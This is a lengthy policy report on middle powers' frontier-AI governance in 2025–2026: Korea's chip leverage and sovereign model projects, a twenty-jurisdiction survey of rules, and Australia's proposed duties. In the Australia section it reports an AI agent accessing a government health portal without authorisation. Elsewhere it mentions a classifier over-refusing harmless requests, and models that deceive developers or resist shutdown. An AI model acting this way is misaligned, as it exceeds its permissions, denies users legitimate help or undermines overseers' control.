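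But access is easier to get than influence. The summit mostly produced investments and partnerships, and Chanlett-Avery and Lee mention no promise by OpenAI or Anthropic about safety testing. Korea's good standing did not protect its Mythos access in June either. A permanent dialogue like the one Kim proposes would be more useful for safety because officials could raise the same request at every meeting, such as a guarantee that an American order would not suddenly cut off a Korean hospital's defences.

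Brookings recommends the kind of cooperation between middle powers that the draft letter might discourage, but it opposes using supply as a threat. It argues that Europe, Japan and Korea depend on the United States for processors, models and cloud services as much as the United States depends on them, and that their supply positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure" because that would invite a confrontation. It wants middle powers to make the mutual dependence visible and let it discourage all sides from sudden action. The worked example supports this advice, since Korea would have most to fear from retaliation. But the approach works only if restraint is mutual, and the United States withdrew access to its models in June without any sign that its need for Korean memory or Japanese photoresist had made it hesitate.

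Others doubt the leverage exists at all. Ajay, the research engineer in Tokyo who works on evaluations for J-AISI, writes that the "leverage of compute is non-existent" and that Singapore, India, Korea and possibly Japan know it. He offers little evidence for this, and elsewhere in the post he describes the means of bargaining for access to models like Mythos as diminishing, which implies that some remain. He is probably right about most of the countries he lists, because they make few parts that AI data centres can't get elsewhere, but the claim is too strong for Korea. Korea can control inputs to the AI supply chain, as Harold (2025) writes in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, a RAND paper for American policymakers. Doing so would be very expensive, however, so in a dispute about AI safety Korea may in practice have almost as little leverage as Ajay claims.

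The advantage could also disappear gradually. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* warns that a country with excellent factories can still be "ultimately substitutable" if foreign companies control the standards and platforms an industry is organised around. Korea's share of HBM rose in 2026, so there is no sign of this yet. But SK hynix's share fell from 64 to 50 per cent in a year as Samsung recovered, which shows how quickly buyers can change suppliers when a good alternative appears.

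### Chips and safety conditions

Governments have restricted chip-related exports for diplomatic or military reasons, but none is publicly known to have made chip supply depend on the safety of an AI model. Japan's 2019 controls grew out of a dispute about history and trust. The 2023 controls were meant to limit China's technology. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa over South Africa's plan to move Taiwan's office out of the South African capital. Taiwan suspended the limits within days, after South Africa asked for talks.

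The United States came closest in January 2025, when the Biden administration published a framework for exports of AI chips. It would have required companies in many countries to meet data-centre security standards before buying large numbers of chips. It also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. These conditions were meant to stop people from stealing models or passing chips on to China. They did not require any developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or delay its release. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, before most of it had taken effect.

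The November 2026 rule has a similar purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting American chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). A Singaporean company that applies for a licence may therefore have to explain who will use the chips, but the announcement does not specify how safe the resulting models must be.

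A safety condition on supply would be new, but it could stop short of an embargo. SK hynix cannot meet all the demand for its memory, so it already must choose which customers to serve first. The Korean government could offer tax relief or cheap loans for new factories on condition that some of the output went first to buyers whose models K-AISI had tested. No one would have to break a contract, and a company such as Google could decide whether earlier delivery was worth a month of testing.

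SK hynix would gain little from such a plan, American officials could call it discrimination, and K-AISI would need many more testers. There is also little uncommitted supply left to offer. SK hynix has already settled the prices and volumes of its HBM for 2027 with its main customers, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (Park, 2026), and some buyers want contracts of more than five years. Global DRAM sales were $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with two-thirds going to Samsung and SK hynix, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (Park, 2026). With sales this strong, the two companies have little reason to let their government add conditions for their best customers.

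## 2025 to autumn 2026: building frontier models at home and refusing to slow down

Korea and Japan have little control over the models that depend on their memory and materials, so both governments have also backed models of their own. Japan's Noetra project focuses on robots and factories. Korea's ministers want a general-purpose model near the frontier, and they had to defend that goal in September 2026 when the heads of leading American companies called for slower development.

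### Korea's model contest

MSIT launched its sovereign foundation model project in June 2025 as an elimination contest to produce a Korean language model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry chose five teams and planned to cut them to two in stages, as Nam (2026) recounts in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Naver, one of the best-known Korean developers, failed to meet the criteria. The start-up Motif Technologies joined late, and four teams took part in the second round in August 2026. The ministry then dropped Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and another start-up, Upstage.

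The ministry planned to give each of the three about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob (2026) writes in *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* that the package also included 10 billion won to buy copyrighted works jointly, 3 to 5 billion won a year for data, and 2 billion won (about $1.5 million) a year to recruit researchers from abroad.

A B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 1,000 B200s would do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in six months, a seventh of Korea's threshold for high-performance AI. The teams were trying to match the performance of models to within 5 per cent, though those models' developers had far more computing power.

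Benchmarks counted for 40 of the second round's 100 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35, and users for 25. The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public. For most of the benchmark points, MSIT used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and office work. Seo reported the teams' scores on that index.

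| Team | Index score | Share of Motif's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 100 per cent | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 79 per cent | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 74 per cent | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 66 per cent | Advanced |

On this index, none of the three surviving teams reached 80 per cent of the score of Motif, a Korean start-up, so all three fell well short of the goal of 95 per cent of the world's best model's score. Motif itself would have met that goal only if that model had scored below 50. It was eliminated despite its higher score because both the experts and the users ranked it last, while SK Telecom finished first with 70.6 points overall, according to Sun Da-hye (2026), in *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개···SKT 70.6점 1위*.

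Not relying on the index alone was defensible, since a developer can tune a model to do well on known tests. The ranking also depends heavily on the test. LG had the best benchmark result in the first round and the worst index score in the second. But only 2.4 points separated the first and last expert scores, and Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, conceded in August that the project's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

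### Safety in the scoring

Safety played a small part in the second round. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, ran a benchmark worth 15 of the 100 points. It covered seven areas: mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the areas had equal weight, safety was worth about two points.

In practice, this benchmark could hardly have decided anything, because the teams' scores were so close. SK Telecom had the top score with 13.4 points, and the average was 13.05 (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Those figures mean the weakest team was at most 1.4 points behind SK Telecom across all seven areas combined.

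The experts also checked that each model met a minimum standard of originality. The published breakdown lists no minimum standard for safety, and K-AISI's regular tests of the contestants' models are not among the scored items. This matters little while the models are clearly weaker than ones anybody can already download, but it would matter much more for a model near the frontier, which is what the ministry now wants.

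### A second and much larger project

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, announced a separate frontier AI project on 2 October. He said that 1,000 chips per team would not be enough to keep up with frontier models, and that companies and experts agreed Korea had to concentrate its resources (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

The government plans to put in about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). The September budget proposal divides this into 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class, 800 billion for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, and 25 billion for talent (Seo 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). The state will buy a stake instead of giving a grant, so that the public can share in any returns, and the companies must match its money with private funds. Even with the private money, the total would be only about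 one per cent of what the five largest American spenders will put into capital projects in 2026.

Korea's goal has changed several times. In July 2026, MSIT promised a Korean model that would rank around the world's top ten by the end of the year (Park Jun-ho, 2026, *과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수*). In October, Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but thought Korea could come close to China's best open models. Park Jong-jin reported a higher aim of surpassing Moonshot AI's and Alibaba's open models. A model at that level would be useful and near the frontier, though probably still behind the best American ones.

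The new cluster would be large enough to reach 10^26 operations, the compute condition in Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act. Even if the Rubin chips were no faster than B200s, 10,000 of them would pass that threshold in about 130 days. The first Korean developer to meet the condition may therefore be one that the government partly owns.

The plan has drawn criticism. Lee Seong-yeob expects Korean companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, which would leave the older project with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", as he told Lee Gyu-lee (2026) for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon rejected the explanation that the AI landscape had changed. He wrote that American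 and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, another lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, demanded records showing who had decided to spend the money. Bae replied that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the presidential office and finance officials. He said some minutes had not yet been written up (Seo 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제*).

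The National Assembly nevertheless passed the 2027 budget on 2 December with the science ministry's 9.4 trillion won for AI intact. The ministry had said it would invite applications once the budget passed, and the project should start in March 2027. The older contest continues alongside it. The ministry will choose the final two teams in February, according to Lee Na-yeon, and each can then join the frontier project or adapt its model to particular industries.

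Korean models may not find users even once they are built. Seo reported that Bae has acknowledged many Korean workplaces run Chinese open-weight models. The government is trying to create demand with a free public chatbot, for which it has budgeted 250 billion won for 2027. Participating companies must use qualifying Korean models for at least half of the service. After the budget vote, Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University argued in Kim Dong-won's *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (2026) that the state should go further and become the first customer of Korean AI companies. He warned that public chatbots could take business away from them.

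### Japan's Noetra

Japan's project has the narrower aim of building models for robots and other machines. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, a public funding body, selected a venture called Noetra to build them. The models are multimodal, meaning they work with images and other kinds of data as well as text. Brookings counts 44 investors, including MUFG Bank. The research effort includes a national research institute, Preferred Networks, Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda.

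Noetra's advantage is data from Japanese factories, which American developers can't collect from the internet. Competing manufacturers will not want to share their data with each other, but they can use federated training. Each company trains a copy of the shared model on site and sends back only the changes to the model, so the raw data never leaves the plant.

China is the main rival here. It accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and has about four and a half times as many in operation as Japan. Brookings therefore advises Japan to avoid competing on price and to focus on customers such as hospitals, railways and power grids, which care who controls their suppliers.

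The planned cluster of about 27,500 Rubin chips is the one that could take Japan past 10^26 operations. It is nearly three times as large as Korea's and equally exposed to American export controls. Noetra matters less directly for frontier safety because its products are meant to move objects and run machinery. A robot that misreads a scene can injure somebody. Product testing can catch many such errors, but it would probably miss a model's ability to help with weapons. If Noetra used its cluster for a large general-purpose model, it would need the same tests as any other frontier developer.

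### The call to slow down and Seoul's answer

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow the development of their most powerful systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined the call the same day, after a series of worrying incidents. Jung Hyun-jung (2026), in *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*, summed up Korea's emerging response as "safe acceleration", which means building faster while improving safety and control.

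Bae made this government policy four days later. He wrote that a leading country adjusting its pace is completely different from a country slowing down when it has to catch up and create new markets at the same time. He argued that Korea should press the accelerator on research and industrial use, and have brakes that work when there is danger. He accepted that some risks were hard to predict, but concluded that Korea had no room to slow down (Park Jong-jin 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'*).

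The presidential council on AI held a seminar on the subject on 1 October, which Seo covered. Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, said that slowing down at home would make the gap with foreign companies permanent and deepen Korea's dependence on them. He said that AI was moving towards systems that improve themselves, and that Korea should acquire that technology before considering safeguards and a slower pace, in line with other countries.

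Kim stands to benefit, since Upstage is one of the three teams left in the contest and could apply to the frontier project. He also puts the steps in the wrong order for safety. A system that repeatedly improves itself is one of the central examples of loss-of-control risk, so a developer needs the safeguards before it has such a system.

Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, was more worried about the law. He said Korea's legal categories of high-impact and high-performance AI could not adequately cover frontier models, whose uses are multiplying and whose behaviour is hard to predict. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence wanted Korea to be able to assess and control dangerous models on its own while working with other countries.

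Ha Jung-woo, the council's standing vice-chair, called safe frontier capability a necessity, linking it to Korea's place in the supply chain and its ambition to be one of the top three AI powers. The American order of June, which had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, made this argument easier to win. According to Park Jong-jin, Bae went further on 6 October and said that Korea should build its capacity with the possibility of superintelligence in mind.

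Japan has been moving in a similar direction. The outline of its new AI bill would require providers of highly capable systems to take safety measures and submit reports, but it sets no limit on how fast they may develop those systems.

### When a follower's restraint matters

Bae's argument depends on what the leaders do. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. "Risk" is the chance of a severe AI accident anywhere in the world over a given period. "Ground" is Korea's economic and strategic gain, in arbitrary points. In this example, Korea stays behind the leaders while they race but draws level if they slow down.

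| | Leaders keep racing | Leaders slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Korea slows down | Risk 10%, ground 0 | Risk 4%, ground 3 |
| Korea tries to catch up | Risk 10%, ground 3 | Risk 6%, ground 5 |

If the leaders keep racing, Korea loses three points by slowing down and nobody is safer. The most dangerous model is still American or Chinese, and an attacker would have little reason to use a weaker Korean one. Bae's argument is sound in this case, which fairly describes the situation in October 2026, when the leaders had proposed a slowdown but had not agreed on one.

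If the leaders do slow down, catching up gains Korea two points and raises the risk from 4 to 6 per cent. Suppose half of the increase comes from Korea's own model and half from the leaders, who would be tempted to speed up again as a rival caught up. Korea might still think catching up was worthwhile, particularly because most of the extra risk would fall on other countries. But Japan, France or Canada could reason the same way. If three followers each added two percentage points, the risk would return to 10 per cent, cancelling the whole benefit of the leaders slowing down.

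Catching up can also add to the risk while the leaders are still racing. If a Korean company openly released a model that was better at cyberattacks than any other downloadable model, attackers would gain a new capability, and nobody could recall the model. They would gain very little if it only matched what Moonshot AI or Alibaba had already released. Trying to surpass those Chinese models is therefore riskier than trying to match them, unless Korea keeps the weights closed or tests the model thoroughly first. Poor security could do similar damage, since a thief could steal the weights from a single careless developer.

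A country with its own frontier developer would, however, have more engineers who understand such models, and it might have more say in international talks about them. K-AISI's hope of inspecting AI for the United States and China also depends on Korea having frontier technology. A national model could help Korea's testers, but building one is a very expensive way to train them. The UK's institute became the leading public tester by hiring specialists and getting access to other developers' models, without a state project to build one.

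Korea could also promise to slow down if the leaders verifiably did so. The promise would not require Korea to slow down while they raced, and it would remove one of their excuses for continuing. Kim Sung-hoon's version would make such a promise harder, because Korea would consider restraint only after it had acquired the most dangerous technology.

### Slowing down, safeguards and tests

The Korean debate often treated safety as a question of speed, although Bae's own image of an accelerator and brakes separates the two. A developer that slows down, by training its next model later or with less compute, loses ground to rivals that keep improving. Safeguards, such as guarding the weights or training a model to refuse help with weapons, cost some money and make the model somewhat less useful, but they do not require a developer to train a weaker model. Public testing capacity costs developers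 even less, since the state pays for most of it.

Safety work would cost little compared with the frontier project. Fifty safety specialists at 200 million won a year each would cost 10 billion won, or about 0.2 per cent of the government's planned stake. The £100 million that Britain first gave its safety institute would be less than 5 per cent of that stake. But safeguards can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's new classifier in June blocked more of these from programmers, and customers may leave a product that refuses too often.

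Testing before release also takes time. If K-AISI needed a month to test a finished model, the developer would start earning money from it a month later. The developer's researchers could start on the next model in the meantime, so the delay would affect sales more than technical progress. If the testers found a serious problem, the delay would be longer, but the country should want a delay in that case.

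As an investor in the frontier project, the Korean government will be able to set conditions that a company must accept before it receives any money, a power it lacks over OpenAI or Anthropic. It could require the company to set a written threshold for severe risks, protect the model's weights and let K-AISI test the model before release. K-AISI would then get practice on a model much closer to the frontier than most of those it tests now, without needing a foreign company's permission. When Ryu briefed reporters in October, MSIT had not yet settled the selection criteria.

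### What has held the developers back

Korean officials mostly attribute the gap to a lack of money and chips. Ryu said investment had to move to "a completely different dimension", and did not blame safety rules in the answers Ahn published. Bae recalled that when MSIT planned the original contest, there were not enough chips to support more companies. Korea's private AI investment in 2025 was less than one per cent of the American figure, a difference large enough to explain much of the gap even if regulation played no part.

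Talent is another constraint, and the new project does little about it. The 25 billion won for talent is about half a per cent of the government's planned spending on chips, data and talent. Ko thinks training new specialists will take so long that universities and small companies should bring in retired experts as mentors. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at KAIST, a leading science university, worries that the rush to catch up will leave too little for young researchers who might invent something new.

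Frontier safety rules can hardly have caused the gap so far. Article 32 took effect only in January 2026 and probably covers no Korean model yet. Japan had no AI law until 2025, and that law still has no penalties. Yet Stanford HAI listed no notable Japanese model for that year, while Korea had eight by the later count. This comparison is crude because the two countries differ in much more than their laws, but it does not support the idea that light rules are enough to produce strong models.

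Other rules do hinder AI development and adoption. Ha called the approvals needed to build data centres an obstacle the government should remove (Nam), and Ko listed copyright, privacy and liability for AI's mistakes among the problems companies face when they adopt it. The network separation rule for banks and the AI Basic Act's labelling duties have also caused problems. A government could simplify any of these rules to help its developers without changing the duties on severe risks.

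Safety rules might still do damage that is hard to see. An investor may avoid a country because of rules it expects later, or a small company may drop a product instead of asking a lawyer about it. Such decisions leave few traces, so the lack of visible damage is only moderate evidence that the damage is small.

Better evidence should come after 2027, if the frontier project trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and MSIT has to decide whether Article 32 applies. The ministry would then be supervising a company that the state has invested in. It could be tempted to find that the model is not advanced or dangerous enough to qualify, and the Act's vague second and third conditions would make that easy.

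## By mid-2026: what twenty comparable jurisdictions had enacted

Korea and Japan are among many jurisdictions trying to govern AI models built in other countries. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty such jurisdictions for anything aimed at general-purpose AI, and published the results in August 2026. They found a lot of relevant text, but very little of it imposes requirements that frontier developers must follow.

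### How the researchers counted

Six of the twenty jurisdictions are in Asia and the Pacific: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia. Five are in Europe (the UK, Switzerland, Germany, France and the EU itself) and four are in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile). The other five are Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. The researchers wanted a wide regional spread and considered which languages the team could read, so their percentages describe these twenty and not middle powers in general.

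A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it contained rules that respond to risks specific to such models. Rules on weapons uplift or loss of control always counted. Every document except a national strategy also had to direct somebody to do something. The researchers found 101 qualifying documents dated up to 30 July 2026 and extracted every provision in four areas.

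| Area | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A duty to assess risks that could seriously harm a sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions send the result to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to measure what a model does or check claims about it | Only six of 136 provisions are in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | A ban on a use, ability or outcome, or a duty to watch for serious incidents | 56 per cent of the 127 bans do not say who would notice a breach |
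| Incident reporting | A duty to notify somebody after serious harm | Only three of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence |

For each provision, the researchers recorded the exact wording, who must act and how strong the obligation is. They recorded a document's legal force separately from the strength of its language, because a ministry can write "must" in guidance that no court would enforce. Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, would count as a binding duty on the developer to assess risks and send the results to a named authority.

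The researchers also recorded "confirmed absences", but only after searching every class of official source and showing the results to an outside expert. If they could not finish the search, they marked the area as uncertain. This distinguishes a country that has no rule from one that nobody has checked. South Africa, for instance, has no rule in any of the four areas. Its only candidate was a draft national policy, which it withdrew in April 2026.

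The final data set has 587 records (382 provisions and 205 absences). Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so most of the absences must be gaps in single documents, which another document from the same country may fill. The number of absences is therefore a poor guide to how many countries lack a rule.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. They read the rules but did not check whether companies follow them. They made one record for each section of a document, so a long law with weak duties can produce more records than a short, strict one. They left out defence and national security, which may include some rules on weapons and cyberattacks, and companies' voluntary promises, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their four areas draw on EU, OECD and G7 texts, which partly explains why the EU does best.

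Nobody on the team could read Korean, German, Arabic or Hebrew well enough to work without translation. Claude and a Mistral model translated those texts and translated them back as a check, and people resolved the differences. Claude also helped extract about 80 per cent of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original.

### Many rules, few of them binding

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, so their rules look similar in scope, but only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none.

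Binding provisions may not address frontier models. Brazil has the second-highest number of binding provisions, but one set governs how courts use AI and another applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither imposes obligations on model developers. A broader AI bill would, but it has been before Brazil's legislature since 2023.

The gap is widest in evaluation. Self-assessment is an option in 90 of the 136 provisions, and independent assessment in only 30. Most provisions that call for a safety test do not specify a passing result, the same problem Japanese companies had with J-AISI's testing tool. Only two provisions, one in the EU's code of practice and one in the UK institute's published approach to testing, call for a test of how much a model adds to what its user could already do. This is the key question for weapons uplift, because a model that repeats a textbook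 is much less dangerous than one that corrects a failed experiment.

Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has enforcement power. It can demand information from developers, run its own tests, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn. If a national safety institute found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it could warn the developer and its own government but could not order a change.

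Schwab and colleagues argue that each country could close this gap by changing its institute's mandate, without waiting for an international agreement. This is legally possible, but developers now show the UK institute unreleased models voluntarily, and they might show less to a body that could fine them. A country that gave its institute new powers would probably need to require developers to provide access at the same time.

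Most of the bans (90) prohibit a use of AI, while 24 prohibit an ability and 13 an outcome. Testers can look for a dangerous ability before release, but police can act on a forbidden use only after somebody has attempted it. The sample contains only one ban on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber abilities, though campaigners for international "red lines" agree that both are dangers. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way to detect a breach.

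A duty to report incidents needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence, two in EU law and one for Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no developer had a binding duty in force to report a serious AI incident. No jurisdiction had a body responsible for combining reports from different companies. If the same fault appeared in three developers' models, each would at most report its own case, and nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

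Non-binding guidance has more effect when it comes from a financial regulator than from most ministries. A bank that ignores its supervisor can expect questions at the next inspection, and in the UAE it risks its licence. Korea's financial guidelines call for companies to report immediately any AI incident that might grow into a risk to the whole financial system. Such guidance can make banks more careful about the models they use, but financial supervisors have no authority over the models' developers.

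### Where Korea and Japan stand

Korea has 16 provisions, eight of them binding, in five documents. It is the only country in the sample to have written its own binding rules that combine a definition, a compute threshold and a duty on the developer. Only Korea and the EU make any duty depend on a property of the model. Elsewhere, duties depend on a company's role or on how someone uses the system.

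Yet none of Korea's risk assessment provisions names a catastrophic risk. They refer to critical infrastructure, public health, basic rights, financial stability and risks in general. A developer could therefore send MSIT a careful assessment without discussing weapons uplift or loss of control. The ministry could object, since Article 32 covers models that may seriously affect human life and safety, but it would have a stronger case if it named those risks in its notice on frontier safety.

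Japan covers all four areas with 25 provisions, none of them in binding law. The AI Promotion Act is a statute, but its duties apply to every kind of AI, so it presumably did not meet the survey's criteria for rules on general-purpose models. Many of Japan's firmest requirements are in its rules for government purchases of generative AI, which affect only companies that want to sell to the state.

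A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". If so, counting only binding provisions understates the Japanese government's influence. But companies don't always obey. By November 2026 some had refused to answer the government's questions under the AI Promotion Act. Companies that expect to deal with the same ministry for years are probably the most likely to comply.

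### Does Korea require developers to evaluate their models?

Schwab and colleagues give two answers to this question. According to their abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU "imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer". In their chapter on evaluation, however, they count Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act as the only two binding provisions that reach the company that built the model. Later in the paper, they again credit Korea with binding evaluation duties.

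The abstract fits the statute better, since the title of Article 30 mentions only "support" for verification and certification. A government can support companies that want certification without requiring every developer to have its model tested.

Article 32 comes closer to requiring evaluation, because a developer can hardly assess a model's risks without testing it, but it does not require an outside evaluator. If Article 30 is not counted, only one of the 136 evaluation provisions binds a model's developer. That provision is the EU's, and it lets the developer do the testing itself.

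### Singapore, Canada and the United Kingdom

Singapore mainly publishes test methods. Its guides cover red-teaming, attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, and the security of training data. AI Verify, its testing framework, names specific technical attacks, which few governments' toolkits do, and also covers weapons uplift. Companies in other countries can use these methods without permission, so the methods can spread further than a law, but developers can also ignore them.

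By the end of July 2026, Singapore's only firm commitment on evaluation was a promise in its 2023 national strategy that the government itself would test frontier models. Its framework for generative AI proposes a basic set of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation for testers. The framework also recommends that companies report incidents above a severity threshold, which Singapore has not set.

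Canada is expanding its testing capacity without imposing a general duty on developers. In its 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, the government promises to expand the national safety institute, which now has "measurement, evaluation and science" in its name. The National Research Council has also advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. An expert the researchers interviewed expected Canada to keep to sector-specific rules because the government wants companies to turn AI research into products. The same expert gave little weight to Canada's voluntary code, which the major frontier developers have not signed.

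Canada has some binding provisions, but none requires anyone to report a serious incident. This is a missed opportunity, because Cohere, a Canadian company, develops general-purpose AI. A reporting duty would apply to at least that company without any dispute over jurisdiction, and the institute would learn from its reports.

The UK relies on tests by agreement. It has 44 provisions in 16 documents. The 12 binding provisions are all in two laws, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. British documents name severe risks more fully than documents from any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but they only make recommendations or describe what the government itself will monitor.

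The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate. Developers gave it access voluntarily, so they could suspend that access without breaking any rule when American pressure interrupted its testing in September 2026. A legal duty to provide access would not have removed that pressure, but it would have forced them to weigh the White House's request against British law.

### Australia's turn to binding duties

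Australia had 45 provisions by July 2026, but the binding ones applied only to particular sectors. About half of its provisions on evaluation come from the state of New South Wales. Agencies there have to ask whether staff can shut an AI system down without resistance, and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These questions come closer to addressing loss of control than most public-sector checklists do, but they apply to the agency using the system, not its developer.

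Australia's federal government had earlier abandoned a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI after two and a half years of consultation and "with almost no explanation", according to Henry Fraser of QUT's law school. It changed course in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian AI Standards, which the government aimed to pass by early 2027, as CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) reported. Much of the early plan concerned copyright and data centres' use of energy and water. By October the government was also consulting on the safety of frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

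A breach of a government website had made that part more urgent. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reported the breach three months later in an email to a generic public inbox. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

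On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce the major risks of their models;
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
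- adapt as technology and the rules change.

A new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that did not comply.

The Australian government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The definition sets no numerical threshold, so it could cover a dangerous model that needed little compute, but a company just behind the leaders may not know whether it is covered. The duties are still a proposal. The article describes the regulator as already established, but Xinhua reports that the planned legislation will create it. The government had not set a date for introducing the bill when Albanese announced it.

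If Parliament passes the duty to allow independent assessment, Australia will go further than Korea's Act or Japan's November outline. The duty's effect will depend largely on details the government has yet to settle. An assessor who sees a model only after release cannot prevent its release, and one whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise it.

The reporting duty already has a recipient and a consequence, but the announcement demanded only rapid notice and set no specific deadline. The trigger also needs careful definition, because the review recommended reporting "misaligned" behaviour as well as cyber incidents, while the announced duty mentions only cybersecurity. Under a narrow reading, a company might not have to report a model that deceived its own developers but did not break into any systems.

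A strict deadline might not have brought news of the Medicare breach much sooner. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident helps only if the company is watching its agents closely enough to notice. The breach also exposed a problem with limiting the duties to companies that operate in Australia, since an agent can reach an Australian server from anywhere.

OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted to attract companies that train models and named copyright licensing as the main barrier. In July, however, Albanese had rejected calls to weaken copyright law. A government has more power over developers that train their models in its country, but developers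 can choose where to train. Strict duties could give them a reason to go elsewhere unless Australia offers something they need, such as cheap power or fast permits for data centres.

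## 2026: joint action and the dispute over influence

Australia's planned duties rely on one country's market. During 2026, other governments tried to get more from frontier developers by acting together. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their declaration, but the governments had no joint rule that either company had to obey.

### From Davos to Paris

In January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the institutions middle powers had relied on were under threat. He proposed "coalitions of the willing", in which like-minded countries act together where those institutions cannot. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they would prefer AI to develop more slowly. Hassabis thought a slowdown would require international collaboration, and Amodei doubted that rival countries could make an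 enforceable agreement.

In *Korea’s role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI*, Miailhe saw these remarks as an opening for Korea. He proposed that countries with large markets agree on shared safety tests, common reporting of serious incidents and basic safeguards before release. Every developer would face the same checks, so none would fear that a less careful rival could undercut it. He argued that a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training failed because no such arrangements existed.

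Miailhe wanted Korea to start with APEC, the forum of Pacific economies that Korea hosted in 2025, and the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD body that Korea was likely to co-chair with Singapore. APEC would be a hard place to start because it works by consensus and both the United States and China are members.

India hosted the next global summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February. The title continued a move away from the word "safety", which the safety institutes' network had also dropped from its name.

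In June, President Lee Jae Myung of Korea attended the G7 summit in Evian, France, as a guest. He spoke mainly about ensuring that developing countries share in the benefits of AI, according to TRT World's *South Korea's Lee highlights AI inequality, pushes for global partnership at G7* (2026). This position could win Korea support among poorer countries, but it includes no requirements for frontier developers.

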